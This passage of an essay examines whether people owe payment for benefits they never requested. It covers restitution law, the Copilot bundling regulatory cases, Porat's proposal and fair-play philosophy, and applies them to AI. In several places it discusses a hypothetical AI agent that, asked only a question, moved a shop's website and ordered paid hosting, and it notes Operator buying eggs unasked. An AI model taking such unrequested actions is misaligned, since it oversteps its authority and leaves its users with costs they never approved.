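Owners may also struggle to prove which part of a bill covers unrequested work. Some of the website agent's work to diagnose the problem, such as reading the settings, would also have helped it plan the move. If the bill lists only tokens, the owner cannot easily separate the cost of the diagnosis from the cost of the move. On a flat monthly plan there may be no extra charge, but the unrequested work can still use up an allowance that the owner needed for something else.

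The extra $90 a month for hosting is a different sort of debt, because the owner owes it to the hosting company, an outsider. That company received an order from the owner's account and had no reason to suspect that the owner had only asked a question. Under the doctrine of apparent authority that Gervais and Nay describe, the owner will probably have to pay until they cancel the plan. The owner's complaint is then against the AI company. The same reasoning would apply to the eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought through Instacart.

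Many AI products also involve a company that the user has never dealt with. A coding agent, for example, may run on a model that the agent's maker rents from another company. A building dispute suggests that if the maker goes bankrupt, the model's supplier cannot collect its unpaid bill from the users who benefited. In *Matthew Lumbers and Warwick Lumbers v W Cook Builders Pty Ltd* (2008), two owners had contracted with one company for a house in Adelaide that cost more than $1 million, but a different company built it. The builder, by then in liquidation, sought payment from the owners. The High Court of Australia held that they owed it nothing.

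The High Court of Australia's headnote to *Lumbers v W Cook Builders Pty Ltd (in liquidation)* (2008) records that the owners of a house had accepted the benefit of the construction work. But they had never asked W Cook Builders to do any of it. Their contract with someone else dealt with the price of the house, and the builder could not bypass that contract by claiming payment from the owners directly.

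### Goods that nobody ordered

The common law gives recipients a good defence, but many people would rather pay a small bill than argue with a company about restitution. Legislatures have therefore made some rules that are simpler and more generous to the recipient.

Under section 3009 of title 39 of the United States Code, which dates from 1970, a person who receives merchandise in the mail without having asked for it may treat it as a gift. They can keep it, use it or throw it away without paying, and the sender may not bill them. This holds even if the goods are valuable to them, so someone who uses an unordered kettle every morning owes nothing for it. Companies can still mail free samples if they mark them clearly, and charities can send goods when they ask for donations.

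The American statute probably does not cover an AI feature that arrives in a software update, because it applies to mailed merchandise. A subscriber who objects to paying for the feature has to rely on the contract or on general consumer law.

European law is broader. Article 27 of the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive covers unsolicited goods, water, gas, electricity, district heating, digital content and services. The consumer does not have to pay for them, and failing to respond does not count as consent. These categories clearly can include an AI feature, but it is harder to decide whether a supply is unsolicited when the consumer already has a continuing contract with the supplier.

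The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem in 2018. The Italian phone companies Wind Tre and Vodafone Italia had sold SIM cards with internet browsing and voicemail already switched on, and customers paid for these services unless they had them turned off. The court held that buying a SIM card did not amount to ordering every paid service the seller had put on it. The sales could be inertia selling, which means supplying something unasked and relying on the customer's inaction to get paid, if the companies had not told customers enough in advance about the services and what they cost.

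The decision helps consumers whose software gains a paid AI feature without a clear explanation. It helps them much less if the company announces the feature and its price before they renew. A private user could also try to use Article 27 to contest charges for an agent's unrequested work, arguing that the extra work was an unsolicited service. The company would answer that the user ordered a metered service and received one, which would lead to the same dispute as in the taxi example. The shop owner could not use Article 27, because it protects consumers and the owner was acting for a business.

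### Copilot at a higher price

Microsoft could charge subscribers for Copilot through their existing contracts by adding it to the product, announcing a new price and relying on automatic renewal. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, reports that from January 2025 existing customers in Britain got Copilot at no extra charge for the rest of their subscription period. On renewal, Microsoft moved them to a more expensive plan that included it, unless they opted out. The annual Personal plan cost £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without, so customers who did nothing paid about 42% more.

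The Australian regulator's case is about what Microsoft told people before they renewed. According to the ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), filed in the Federal Court that October, Microsoft emailed each subscriber at least 30 days before renewal and again seven days before. Neither email mentioned the cheaper plan without Copilot, which Microsoft calls "Classic".

According to the ACCC, the Classic plan appeared only on the page after a subscriber selected "Cancel subscription" in their account settings. Subscribers therefore had to start cancelling before they could learn that they could keep Word and Excel without paying more. The regulator alleges that Microsoft did this deliberately, to get more people onto the expensive plans.

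The regulator relies on consumer law about misleading statements, and its case is neither a claim for restitution against the subscribers nor a defence to one. But its complaint closely resembles the argument about free acceptance. A person freely accepts a benefit only if they had a chance to reject it, and most people do not look for a cheaper plan behind a button marked "Cancel". If the allegations are right, renewal is very weak evidence that subscribers wanted Copilot.

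Microsoft at first sounded apologetic. Soon after the case began, iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* quoted a company statement that said, "In hindsight, we could have been clearer". Microsoft emailed subscribers to express regret and offered refunds to eligible ones who switched to the Classic plan. Like the renewal, this remedy relied on inertia, because subscribers who did nothing stayed on the plan with Copilot.

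Microsoft is contesting the case in court. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, sets out the defence it has filed. Microsoft accepts that neither the emails nor its blog post mentioned the Classic plan. It argues that delivering new features as they become available is "the essence of a subscription software model", and that Copilot was another such improvement. It calls the Classic plan a temporary "retention offer" for people who were already leaving, and points out that the plan would not get further AI updates. It also says that its emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and that an article and a blog post in January 2025 did mention the Classic plan.

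The argument about subscriptions amounts to saying that subscribers had requested Copilot in advance. It has some merit, because people who pay for software by the year expect it to change and would be annoyed if Microsoft asked their permission for every new font. But agreeing to receive improvements is not the same as agreeing to pay much more for a particular one. Microsoft also weakened the argument by offering the old product at the old price to anyone who got far enough through the cancellation process.

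Maddocks also doubts the defence will succeed. Australian courts look at the overall impression a message gives an ordinary consumer, and the emails presented a choice between paying more and leaving. The firm thinks that later articles, and a switch that let people disable Copilot, would not necessarily correct that impression. The switch seems particularly irrelevant, because turning off an unwanted feature does little to refuse it if the price stays the same.

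The court had not decided the case when Maddocks wrote in July 2026. According to the ACCC, the maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit obtained or, if the court cannot determine that benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach period.

Two European regulators have since opened their own investigations. On 26 June 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced an investigation into whether Microsoft had moved consumers to a more expensive plan by default without explaining the change clearly. The authority thinks this may have been an "aggressive" practice that unduly restricted consumers' freedom of choice. Its announcement does not use the term "inertia selling", which EU law also classifies as an aggressive practice. Microsoft said it would cooperate and was committed to complying with Italian consumer law,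 as Segreti reported for Reuters.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its case on 27 July. The CMA's *Microsoft* (2026), the public record of the investigation, schedules evidence gathering for the rest of the year and states that the regulator has made no finding. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. New British subscription rules should follow in spring 2027, but the investigation relies on existing law.

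The Australian case also raises the question of what Copilot was worth to people who never wanted it. For subscribers who would have switched to the Classic plan had they known about it, the ACCC measures the loss as the full difference in price, which is A$50 a year on the Personal plan and A$40 on the Family plan. It deducts nothing for the value of Copilot. That makes sense for subscribers who never opened Copilot, but the formula gives the same loss even if they ended up using it every day.

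## The economic case for making recipients pay

A driver who carelessly dents a parked car has to pay for the damage, but a homeowner who raises the price of every house on the street by restoring a derelict front garden can't collect anything from the neighbours. Economists call both side effects externalities and find the difference in treatment odd. Having to pay for harm gives people a reason to do less of it, and being able to collect for benefits would presumably lead them to provide more.

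Porat (2009), in *Private Production of Public Goods*, tries to explain the difference and proposes to reduce it. In his main example, a landowner is considering a building that would cost 15 and be worth 10 to the owner and 10 to the neighbours, a net gain of 5. An owner who paid for it alone would lose 5, and so needs at least that much from the neighbours. But each neighbour knows that they will benefit from the building whether or not they contribute. If enough of them refuse to pay and hope that others will, the owner drops the plan and everybody loses out.

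### A limited duty to pay

Porat's remedy is an "expanded duty of restitution", under which recipients would have to pay for some benefits they never requested. The duty would apply only if all five of these conditions held:

1. High bargaining costs, including those that free riding causes, prevent the parties from agreeing on payment.
2. The risk that a court will overvalue the benefit is low.
3. Enforcing the duty costs less than the duty is worth.
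4. The market cannot produce the benefit.
5. The government will not produce it.

The recipient would then owe the lower of two amounts:

payment = min(*b*, *s* × *C*)

Here *b* is the benefit that the recipient indisputably gained, *C* is the reasonable cost of producing the whole benefit, and *s* is the recipient's share of that benefit. The neighbours get half the value of the building, so they owe the lower of 10 and 7.5. They pay 7.5, the owner bears the other 7.5, and each side ends up 2.5 better off.

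Limiting the payment to a share of the cost discourages people from making a business of uninvited improvements, because someone who recovers only part of their costs gains nothing unless they also wanted the benefit themselves. Porat argues that the same limit would deter people from creating dangers to charge for removing them. Someone who increased a risk by 10 and then removed it at a cost of 1 could recover no more than 1.

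Courts already order payment in a few similar cases, such as when one co-owner pays for upkeep that a shared property needs. These exceptions mostly protect things people already own, and the parties usually have some existing connection. Porat would drop both restrictions. If the residents of thirty homes could not agree to hire a night patrol, one of them could hire it anyway and bill the others, provided their insurance premiums fell. A flat owner who persuaded the local government to allow an extra storey could bill the owners of twenty other top-floor flats that rose in value.

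### Vetoes and free rides

Porat explains why courts compel payment for harms but rarely for benefits by imagining a rule that nobody may expose others to a risk without their permission. A factory with a thousand neighbours would need all of them to agree, so any one could hold out for a large part of the factory's profit. Driving would be impossible under the same rule. Courts avoid this problem by letting people take many risks and making them pay for the harm afterwards, so that no potential victim has a veto.

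Recipients of a benefit cannot veto the project that provides it. A project that would help a thousand people can go ahead if 900 of them contribute, or perhaps only 500, because each person who refuses to pay withholds only one share. Free riding can still prevent worthwhile projects, as in the building example, but Porat thinks holdouts do more damage, so the need to compel payment is greater for harms. His argument depends on some people being honest about what they want. He accepts that if everyone behaved strategically, free riding could be just as destructive.

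*Why Can't I Sue for Benefits?*, an unsigned course note, offers a different explanation, based on threats. If nobody were liable for nuisance, a person could easily threaten to play loud music every night until the neighbours paid for quiet. For benefits, the corresponding threat is to leave one's own house unpainted until the neighbours contribute. That threat works only for someone who wanted to paint the house anyway, so opportunities to make it are much rarer.

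Both explanations treat free riding as a real but tolerable cost. For the legal scholar Daniel Friedmann, there is also a principle at stake.

### The freedom not to buy

In *Unjust Enrichment, Pursuance of Self-Interest, and the Limits of Free Riding*, Friedmann (2003) argues that freedom of contract has a negative side, the freedom not to pay for things one never agreed to acquire. Someone who has to pay for a neighbour's project has less money to spend on what they would have chosen. Friedmann also doubts that a developer planning an entertainment park needs the neighbours' money. If the park looks profitable, the developer will probably build it anyway, and if it doesn't, the developer can invest in something else.

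Friedmann is more sympathetic to a landowner who must build a dike or watch a river flood the land. The dike will also protect a neighbour, who may refuse to share the cost for that reason. When people spend money to save their own property and cannot avoid saving closely connected interests as well, Friedmann would generally let them recover part of the cost, sometimes even if the recipient objects. He therefore disagrees with Porat mainly about new gains. He might have allowed recovery for the Knauses' dam, but he notes that it was unclear whether the repair was crucial or had prevented any flooding.

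In reply to the objection from autonomy, Porat says that his duty would apply only when the parties could not have made a bargain, and that recipients would very rarely pay more than they gained. This reply is convincing when the gain is in money. A household that saves $300 on insurance and owes $200 for the patrol is $100 better off whatever its tastes. He also points out that governments charge people for public goods through taxes. That comparison is weaker, because voters can elect and remove a government but not the neighbour. In exceptional cases, Porat would require a government licence or a vote among the recipients, though he concedes that people might vote in favour only if they got a discount.

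The objection about valuation is harder to answer. Saul Levmore's *Explaining Restitution* (1985), as Porat summarises it, suggests that courts normally deny these claims because they cannot tell what a benefit is worth to the recipient. Suppose the neighbours value the building at 4, but a court puts its value to them at 10. They pay 7.5 and lose 3.5, while the owner gains 2.5, even though the building cost 15 and is worth only 14 to all of them together.

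Levmore also points out that even if courts valued benefits perfectly, forcing people to pay for them could distort their spending, because what people choose to buy depends on how much money they have. A pensioner whose house gains $20,000 in value has no extra cash to pay for the improvement. Porat would let such recipients wait to pay until they sell, with the debt secured on the house. He would also exclude benefits that are too hard to measure, such as a new park that leaves house prices unchanged. These limits help a pensioner who is short of cash, but not someone who liked the street as it was.

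Bar-Gill and Bebchuk (2007), in *Consent and Exchange*, show that a right to payment could cause harm even if courts made no errors on average. It would give sellers a put option, a right to sell at a set price whether or not the other side wants to buy. If courts know only the average value of a service, a seller of a bad one can threaten to supply it and claim the average price, and then be paid not to.

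Buyers who value the service less than average would also leave the market. Suppose three buyers value it at 2, 7 and 9, and a court sets the price at the average, 6. The buyer who values it at 2 would lose by taking part, so he leaves. If the court then averages the remaining two values, the price rises to 8 and the buyer who values it at 7 leaves too, although the service may have cost far less than 7 to provide.

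Porat replies that Bar-Gill and Bebchuk assume the parties can bargain easily, whereas the duty to pay he proposes applies only when they cannot. This defends his proposal in the case of the thirty homes, but the proposal then excludes any seller who could have asked first.

### An agent and its own user

Porat's article does not discuss AI agents, so applying his conditions to them is an inference. The agent that moved the shop's website clearly fails the bargaining condition, since it could have asked the owner first. Free riding was not a problem, because the agent could have left the website alone if the owner refused to pay. The agent also fails the market condition, since the owner could have bought the move from the AI company or a freelancer.

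Bar-Gill and Bebchuk's objection therefore applies in full. A company that could charge for whatever its agent improved would hold a put option against every customer, which the agent could exercise many times a day at little cost. Customers who gained least from the extra work, such as shops with thin profit margins, would have the most reason to stop using agents.

The risk of overvaluation is also high. Porat thinks businesses are easy to assess because they mostly want money, but the AI company can see the shop's extra $400 in sales without knowing whether the shop made a profit on them. It would also be valuing its own work, probably from a report its own agent wrote. A court could check the claim against market prices. Wonnell (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on the economics of restitution, observes that when many people offer a service at a given fee, no single provider can confer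 a benefit worth more than that fee. If a rival agent would have moved the website for $5, the company could claim at most $5, however much sales rose, and such claims will shrink as agents get cheaper.

To apply the limit based on cost, a court would have to ask what the computing cost the company. If the court used the $60 on the owner's bill instead, the company would earn its usual profit margin on work nobody ordered, and the limit would no longer discourage it from doing more.

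Small benefits in large numbers create a problem that Porat did not have to consider. He expected people who conferred benefits to sue for payment, and thought most would not bother over small amounts. An AI company with a customer's card details can take the money without suing. The customer then has to decide whether $60 is worth an argument, and many will decide it isn't. Even when the benefit is clear, as when an agent cancels a duplicate backup subscription, the customer would have no duty to pay under Porat's proposal if the agent could have asked first.

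### A patch for everyone

Open-source software is a more promising case, because anyone may use it for free and many companies build their products on the same code. Suppose an agent finds a security flaw in that code and writes a patch, which the maintainers publish. Everyone who updates is safer, including those who paid nothing for the search. Thousands of users could never all agree to share the cost, and each would prefer somebody else to pay, which is the free-riding problem Porat wants to solve.

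But with thousands of users, the condition about enforcement fails. Porat says his duty would not be worthwhile if the building had thousands of neighbours who each gained a small and different amount. Some users of the software never run the faulty part and gain nothing from the patch, while others avoid an attack they will never know about. The patch may also break programs that relied on the old behaviour, and Porat would not apply the duty where a project imposes significant costs on other people. The case for making others pay is weaker still if the company would have written the patch anyway for its own products.

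A small group of users might meet the conditions. For example, twelve banks might depend on the same obscure program, and a $24,000 repair might save each bank $5,000 in insurance premiums. A bank that commissioned the repair and paid the full cost would lose $19,000. If each of the other eleven owed it a one-twelfth share, or $2,000, it would recover $22,000, and every bank would come out $3,000 ahead.

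The bargaining condition is the doubtful one here, because twelve banks can hold a meeting. Porat thinks that even five recipients may fail to agree when each hopes to avoid paying, so a failed meeting might be enough to satisfy it. A court would still have to distinguish a bank that was bluffing from one that had already decided to replace the program. AI agents could make it easier to contact everyone and propose terms, but recipients would still be tempted to let others pay.

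The money would go to the bank that commissioned the repair. Friedmann discusses a similar case, *Felton v. Finely*, in which two heirs hired a lawyer to contest a will, and their success also benefited heirs who had refused to take part. He thinks the court was right to reject the lawyer's claim against those who refused, because a supplier with a contract must seek payment from its own customer. In his view, the two heirs who hired the lawyer should have been able to claim a contribution from the others. An AI company that sells a bank the use of its agent is in the lawyer's position, and would have a claim only if it had paid for the repair on its own account.

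Porat and Scott (2018), in *Can Restitution Save Fragile Spiderless Networks?*, develop a version for businesses that cooperate without a central organiser, as in Silicon Valley. A business could claim only if its costs exceeded its own gains, and it could recover no more than the difference. By that measure, the neighbours would owe 5 for the building instead of 7.5, and the owner would only break even. Porat and Scott expect the right to be useful mainly as a background rule that encourages businesses to agree on how to share costs. They also warn that legal claims could crowd out the trust that holds such networks together. Open-source projects depend heavily on that kind of trust. A maintainer who thought a free patch might expose users to a bill would have good reason to reject it.

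## Whether receiving benefits creates a duty of fair play

People may have a moral duty to give something back for an unrequested benefit even when a court won't make them pay for it. Porat's proposal was about what judges should enforce. Philosophers have argued about the moral question since the 1950s, mostly to explain why people should obey the law and pay taxes when hardly anyone has agreed to do so.

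The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave an influential answer in 1955. He held that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that limit what each may do, those who have kept the rules have a right to expect the same from everyone who has benefited. Philosophers call this the principle of fair play, or fairness. Under this principle, beneficiaries owe it to the other participants to follow the rules, even if officials enforce them.

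The political philosopher John Rawls set out fuller conditions in 1964. As Simmons reports in *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979), a person must do their part in a scheme if:

1. the scheme is just and benefits the people in it;
2. it produces those benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates;
3. cooperating requires some sacrifice, or at least limits each person's freedom;
4. a person could still enjoy the benefits without cooperating, as long as nearly everyone else did their part; and
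5. the person has accepted the benefits.

*Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (Tosi, 2018) gives the example of a railway with ticket machines but no barriers. Someone who walks past the machines and boards has not promised to pay, and the train would have run anyway. Under the principle of fair play, this is still wrong. The service exists because other passengers buy tickets, and the free rider claims an exemption that those passengers have not claimed for themselves.

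Simmons doubts that the second condition matters. He imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although half the residents could water without affecting it. The rule is inefficient, but a resident who ignores it still takes advantage of those who obey. The fifth condition, acceptance, has caused much more argument. Hart had required only that a person benefit, and most of the hard cases depend on the difference between benefiting and accepting benefits.

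### Loudspeakers and unwanted books

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his best-known example, some people find a public address system and decide to entertain their neighbourhood. They assign each of the 365 adults a day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. One resident sometimes opens a window to listen and enjoys it. After 138 days, that resident's turn comes.

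Nozick thinks the resident may refuse. He is arguing against Hart's claim that people who benefit from others' rule-keeping must keep the rules themselves. The resident has benefited, and the neighbours have given up days of their own under a rule that assigns everyone a day. But the resident would rather have no broadcasts at all than give up a day for them.

Nozick considers amending the principle to require that each person's benefit outweigh the burden of their share. He doubts that this is enough, because someone who barely gained would owe the same full day as neighbours who loved the broadcasts. Simmons answers that a fair share need not be an equal one. The person who barely gained might owe an hour, and the enthusiasts a day and a half.

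In another of Nozick's examples, people thrust books into strangers' houses and then demand payment. The recipients have done nothing to get the books, though a book may be worth more than its price. Nozick uses the example to argue against a more general idea, that a person can create a debt simply by giving somebody something valuable. He adds that a group cannot do this either. In his view, getting organised gives the neighbours no power over the resident, and they still need the resident's consent.

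### Benefits taken and benefits received

Simmons thinks Nozick is right about both cases but has not refuted Rawls, because the resident and the strangers never accepted anything. He asks us to imagine a mad doctor who kidnaps a man and injects him with an experimental drug that makes him stronger and cleverer. The man has benefited, but it would be absurd to say he accepted the benefit.

On Simmons's account, a person accepts a benefit only if they either try to get it and succeed, or take it "willingly and knowingly". Someone can do this without consenting to the scheme that provides the benefit. In one example, a neighbourhood's tap water turns yellow and most residents vote to dig a well. Jones angrily refuses to take part, but once the others have dug the well and paid for it, he sneaks out every night to fetch water. He has plainly refused consent, yet he seems to owe a share of the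 work.

People can easily avoid the well, so Simmons calls its water a "readily available" benefit. Other benefits are "open", meaning that people cannot avoid them without considerable inconvenience. The resident could escape the loudspeakers only by staying indoors with the windows shut. People can still accept an open benefit, but only if they know that it comes from other people's cooperation, think it worth what they must contribute in return, and do not regard it as forced on them.

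This makes the principle more lenient than many people would expect. Simmons describes Willie, a tenant in a neighbourhood where residents spend their weekends gardening. Willie loves the gardens but would rather live somewhere ugly than give up his free time, so he doesn't help. His neighbours would call him a free rider. Simmons compares him with Sam, a salesman who works in those streets eight hours a day and sees just as much of the gardens. Telling Sam to pull weeds would be laughable, and Simmons thinks that Willie owes no more than Sam does.

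The same reasoning excuses most citizens from duties of fair play to the state. The benefits of government are mostly open benefits. Simmons thinks many people consider them overpriced, while others see them as something they buy with their taxes, and neither group has accepted them in his sense. He also doubts that a modern state is a cooperative scheme, since few citizens think of themselves as working together for a common purpose.

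### Goods that everyone needs

Willie's case is persuasive partly because so little is at stake. Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, argues that Nozick's examples work for the same reason. He replaces the loudspeakers with an army. Hostile neighbours surround a small territory and announce that they will massacre its inhabitants, who respond by introducing compulsory military service. One man would prefer not to serve, and enough others do to keep him safe. The scheme grew up around him, as the broadcasts did in Nozick's example, but Klosko has little doubt that he must do his part.

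Klosko therefore drops acceptance as a requirement for some public goods. People who receive such a good owe a contribution if it is worth the burden of contributing, it is indispensable to an acceptable life, and the scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. He calls indispensable goods "presumptive", because we may presume that people want them whatever else they want. Examples are defence, clean air and enough water in a drought. Loudspeakers are "discretionary", because people can do without them.

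Even a presumptive good may not be worth the burden of providing it. Klosko thinks that the defenders of the Alamo, a Texan garrison surrounded by a Mexican army in 1836, could not have obliged a dissenter to stay and fight, because resistance had so little chance of success. He also argues that a scheme which already supplies essentials may ask for contributions to discretionary goods, such as good roads, as long as the whole package remains fair and worth what people contribute. A group that offers only loudspeakers cannot use this argument, because it supplies no essentials.

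Richard Arneson and Garrett Cullity also argue that people can have a duty to contribute toward benefits they have not accepted. Song (2023) sets out their views in *Fairness, Benefits, and Voluntary Acceptance* before arguing against them. Arneson holds that a person cannot escape the duty through unreasonable beliefs. His example is a racist who rejects a scheme because it gives black and white members the same return on their contributions.

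Under Cullity's more elaborate test, a person owes a contribution if the scheme benefits them, distributes its demands fairly and is worth the burden it imposes. The duty does not arise, however, if treating those demands as binding would commit us, in fairness, to treating so many others as binding that practically everyone would be worse off. This exception probably rules out a duty in the loudspeaker case, since neighbours who could impose a rota for broadcasts could also impose one for street theatre.

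Cullity supports his view with a case in which fishing boats have polluted a lake so badly that the catch is at risk. Every fisherman but one agrees to stop polluting and to help maintain the lake. The last one says he is carrying on as he always has, and that the others can find another lake if they don't want to benefit him. He seems to be acting unfairly. But he is also still polluting water that the others fish in, which would be wrong even if the cleaner lake did him no good, so the case does not clearly show that receiving a benefit put him under a duty.

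### People who say they do not want it

In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, Klosko is suspicious of people who say they do not want national defence and will not pay for it. They lose nothing by refusing a public good that they will receive anyway. Suppose Beth needs a kidney but refuses one, expecting to die. If the doctors sedate her and transplant it anyway, she owes nothing to the organ-sharing scheme that supplied it. But if she wants the kidney and refuses only because she knows the doctors will ignore her, she owes a contribution despite her refusal.

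Anyone who rejects national defence can do what the second Beth did, because the army will protect them regardless. Klosko therefore requires that the refusal be sincere and that the person have reasonable grounds for it. A useful check, his "alternative test", is whether they can explain how they would manage if refusing the benefit really did stop it. Someone who plans to repel an army with a pistol fails, but a devout pacifist who would accept invasion rather than armed protection may pass.

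Sincerity is not enough for Klosko, because people can come to believe what it suits them to believe. Renzo (2013), in *Fairness, self-deception and political obligation*, accepts this worry but gives the person's real wishes more weight. He imagines a government that responds to a virus by adding an antidote to the water supply, paid for by a special tax. Anna doesn't want to pay, and knows that she will get the antidote anyway. She dwells on her strong immune system until she sincerely believes that she doesn't need it. Renzo finds it hard to accept the implication of Simmons's account that Anna owes nothing because she has not accepted the antidote willingly.

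Renzo proposes asking what Anna would want if her wish to avoid paying had not distorted her judgement. If she would still refuse the antidote, she has no duty of fair play, however foolish the refusal. Nobody can observe what she would have wanted, so Renzo distinguishes having a duty from being someone others may treat as having one. When a good is indispensable, the authorities may require a contribution from anyone who cannot give plausible reasons for rejecting the good, even though some of those people may owe nothing.

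This compromise is attractive for a tax office, which has to act without knowing what people really think. But someone with a genuine objection who cannot express it well will sometimes pay when a more articulate person does not.

Song defends the acceptance requirement more firmly. In his example, poisonous algae have spread through a village's only lake, and the one filter that works is made from cows' stomachs, so the villagers spend a day each month slaughtering cattle. A vegetarian villager would sincerely rather drink the bad water than have the cows killed, but she cannot avoid drinking the clean water. Song thinks she does nothing unfair by not joining in the slaughter. He argues that Cullity's fisherman seems unfair because Cullity gave him no believable reason for preferring a dirty lake.

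Song then asks what it means for the vegetarian to have benefited. Cleaner water is good for her health, but the slaughter violates her scruples. He sees no way to weigh one against the other without asking what she wants, all things considered. If he is right, a theory that relies on benefits alone has to consider acceptance after all. Lawyers face the same difficulty when a recipient pleads subjective devaluation.

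Song's argument is convincing when people differ in what they value, but less so when they are wrong about the facts. A woman who wants to keep her house dry, but believes that the river never floods, benefits from a dike by her own standards even though she says she doesn't want one. Song would hold her to the duty if she were to blame for her mistake. Renzo would do so only if she had talked herself into the false belief to avoid paying.

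### Paying in one's own way

Someone who plainly owes a contribution may still want to choose what it is. The philosopher Jiafeng Zhu argues that the principle of fair play cannot take away this choice, so a duty to reciprocate need not be a duty to obey the rules. In an example that he and Brookes Brown discuss, John runs on paths that his neighbours clean every Saturday. He refuses to help clean, but every week he bakes them cakes, which they very much enjoy.

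Tosi answers by comparing fair play with contract. Someone who has agreed to paint a fence cannot deliver cakes of equal value instead, because the agreement settles what they owe. Tosi thinks that a scheme's rules likewise settle what its beneficiaries owe, and that accepting the benefits takes the place of signing. The comparison works well for the railway, where passengers can read the fares before they board, but less well for people who had no chance to decline the benefits.

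In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, Klosko (2025) argues that whether receiving benefits creates a duty of fair play depends on the scheme. In one example, Dolores dislikes driving, so she repays the neighbours who take her children to school by writing a poem in their honour. She may think the poem took as much effort as the driving, while the neighbours disagree. People tend to overrate their own contributions, but the neighbours may be biased too. They can negotiate, and if that fails, Dolores can find another way to get her children to school.

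Nobody can negotiate separately with every user of a public good. For goods that people can live without, Klosko generally lets recipients decide what a fair contribution is. He considers a public radio station that asks listeners for $10 a month. Its managers cannot show that every listener gets $10 worth of enjoyment, and the station's closure would not be a catastrophe. A regular listener who gives a smaller amount that they believe is fair may be doing nothing wrong.

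Klosko is much stricter about essentials. Alicia, who is 18, would rather make films about the army than serve in it for two years, and she points out that the country is already well defended. Klosko replies that if the army needs only half of those eligible, being excused is itself a benefit that the country should distribute fairly, perhaps by lottery, and that Alicia therefore cannot excuse herself. Citizens will disagree about what counts as a fair contribution. Klosko would settle this by democratic vote, because a vote treats them as equals even when it produces the wrong answer.

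### Why gratitude is different

Gratitude differs from fair play partly because it depends on what the giver intended, though some philosophers suspect that the two are the same. If a farmer drains a field to save his crops and this also dries out the cellar next door, the neighbour can be delighted without owing him thanks, because he was not trying to help. A stranger who jumps into a river to save a child and fails may deserve a great deal of gratitude even though the attempt benefited no one.

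A duty of fair play does not depend on the goodwill of those who provide the benefit. Passengers who buy train tickets are usually thinking about getting to work, but a free rider still wrongs them by not paying. Tosi adds that gifts come without rules requiring repayment. A friend who gave a birthday present and later sent an invoice would have imposed something rather than given it. People may criticise an ungrateful recipient, but the giver seldom has a right to demand anything, and a warm thank-you is often sufficient.

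Duties of gratitude and fair play can apply together. Klosko notes that Americans commonly thank soldiers for their service, on top of whatever they owe under the law. If engineers work unpaid for years on software that makes everyone's devices safer, their users may well owe them thanks. It doesn't follow that the engineers, or a company acting on their behalf, could bill the users.

### When AI makes things cheaper for everyone

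None of these philosophers was writing about AI, so what follows is an inference from their conditions. Suppose a bakery uses an AI agent to order its flour, wastes less, and lowers the price of a loaf by 20 cents. A customer who has never used an AI system saves about $20 a year. Does she owe anything to the company that made the agent?

A recipient could owe a company fair play even if the company was only trying to make money. Song (2012), in *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, points out that tennis players owe each other fair play while trying to win, and that rival computer companies cooperate on shared standards. He thinks a scheme needs only to produce benefits and require participation, without the sense of common purpose that Simmons considers necessary.

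Even under this looser test, the customer has no duty of fair play. Nobody has asked bread buyers to do anything for the agent, so she has not broken a rule that others have kept. She paid the bakery for her bread, and the bakery paid the AI company for its agent. Cullity's exception supports the same conclusion. If she owed something for the cheaper loaf, she would also owe the makers of refrigerators, shipping containers and every other invention that has lowered prices, and practically everyone would be worse off if all of them could collect.

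People who use an AI service directly, however, can have a duty of fair play. If a company offers a limited number of free questions a day, someone who opens twenty accounts to get around the limit is like the passenger who skips the ticket machine, because they break a rule that other users follow and that keeps the service available. This duty falls only on people who seek out the service, so Microsoft's subscribers could not incur it merely because Copilot appeared in their software.

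A company may also promise that its AI will benefit all of humanity. That could be a reason to think well of the company, but it weakens any later claim to repayment, because the company has presented the benefit as a gift. Song reports Simmons's view that people who work together out of charity, expecting nothing back, do not place their beneficiaries under a duty of fair play.

The burdens of AI also fall largely on people who have not agreed to carry them. Investors and staff take part by choice and hope to be paid. Writers whose work trained a model, people who live beside a noisy data centre, and workers whom the model replaces may have had no choice. Hart's principle gives rights to those who have submitted to a scheme's rules, and most of these people have not. Any claim they have is more likely to be for compensation or a fair share of the gains.

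Their losses still affect what anyone could ask of them. An illustrator who saves $600 a year because of AI but loses $15,000 in commissions has not received a benefit worth its cost. Klosko's requirement of fair distribution also protects her. If a scheme left her to bear so much of the cost while its owners grew rich, they could hardly ask her for a further contribution.

Song uses surveys to argue, against Simmons, that most Americans willingly accept what their government provides. In one long-running survey, 91.4% of respondents rated paying one's taxes at five or higher on a seven-point scale of importance. A survey about AI would have to ask whether people would accept its benefits at a particular price, not only whether they are uneasy about it, because people can think a technology is moving too fast and still want its benefits. Even then, the survey would not settle what any one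 person owes.

### A public system that people need

The case for a duty is strongest when a democratic government uses AI to supply something essential. A hypothetical example is a national system that reads clinic records to detect outbreaks of deadly infections early. The legislature sets its rules and independent auditors check it. It costs each adult $30 a year in tax. If at least 70% of residents let it read their records, it works and makes everyone safer, including those who refuse.

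Klosko counts protection from deadly infectious diseases among the indispensable goods. If the system does provide it, his conditions support a duty to pay the $30. The tax would be fairly easy to justify even if the system were useful but not indispensable, because he allows a government that already supplies essentials to add discretionary goods. A private company with no prior claim on people could not use this argument.

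Whether residents must share their data is a harder question. A resident who keeps her records private may say that the system has enough without hers. Klosko's answer to Alicia applies here, since the system can do without up to 30% of residents and she has no right to reserve one of those places for herself. But sharing medical records burdens some people much more than others. A woman hiding from a violent former husband might reasonably value her privacy far above $30, and above the protection she gets in return. A fair scheme would need to exempt people like her, and perhaps let them contribute something else.

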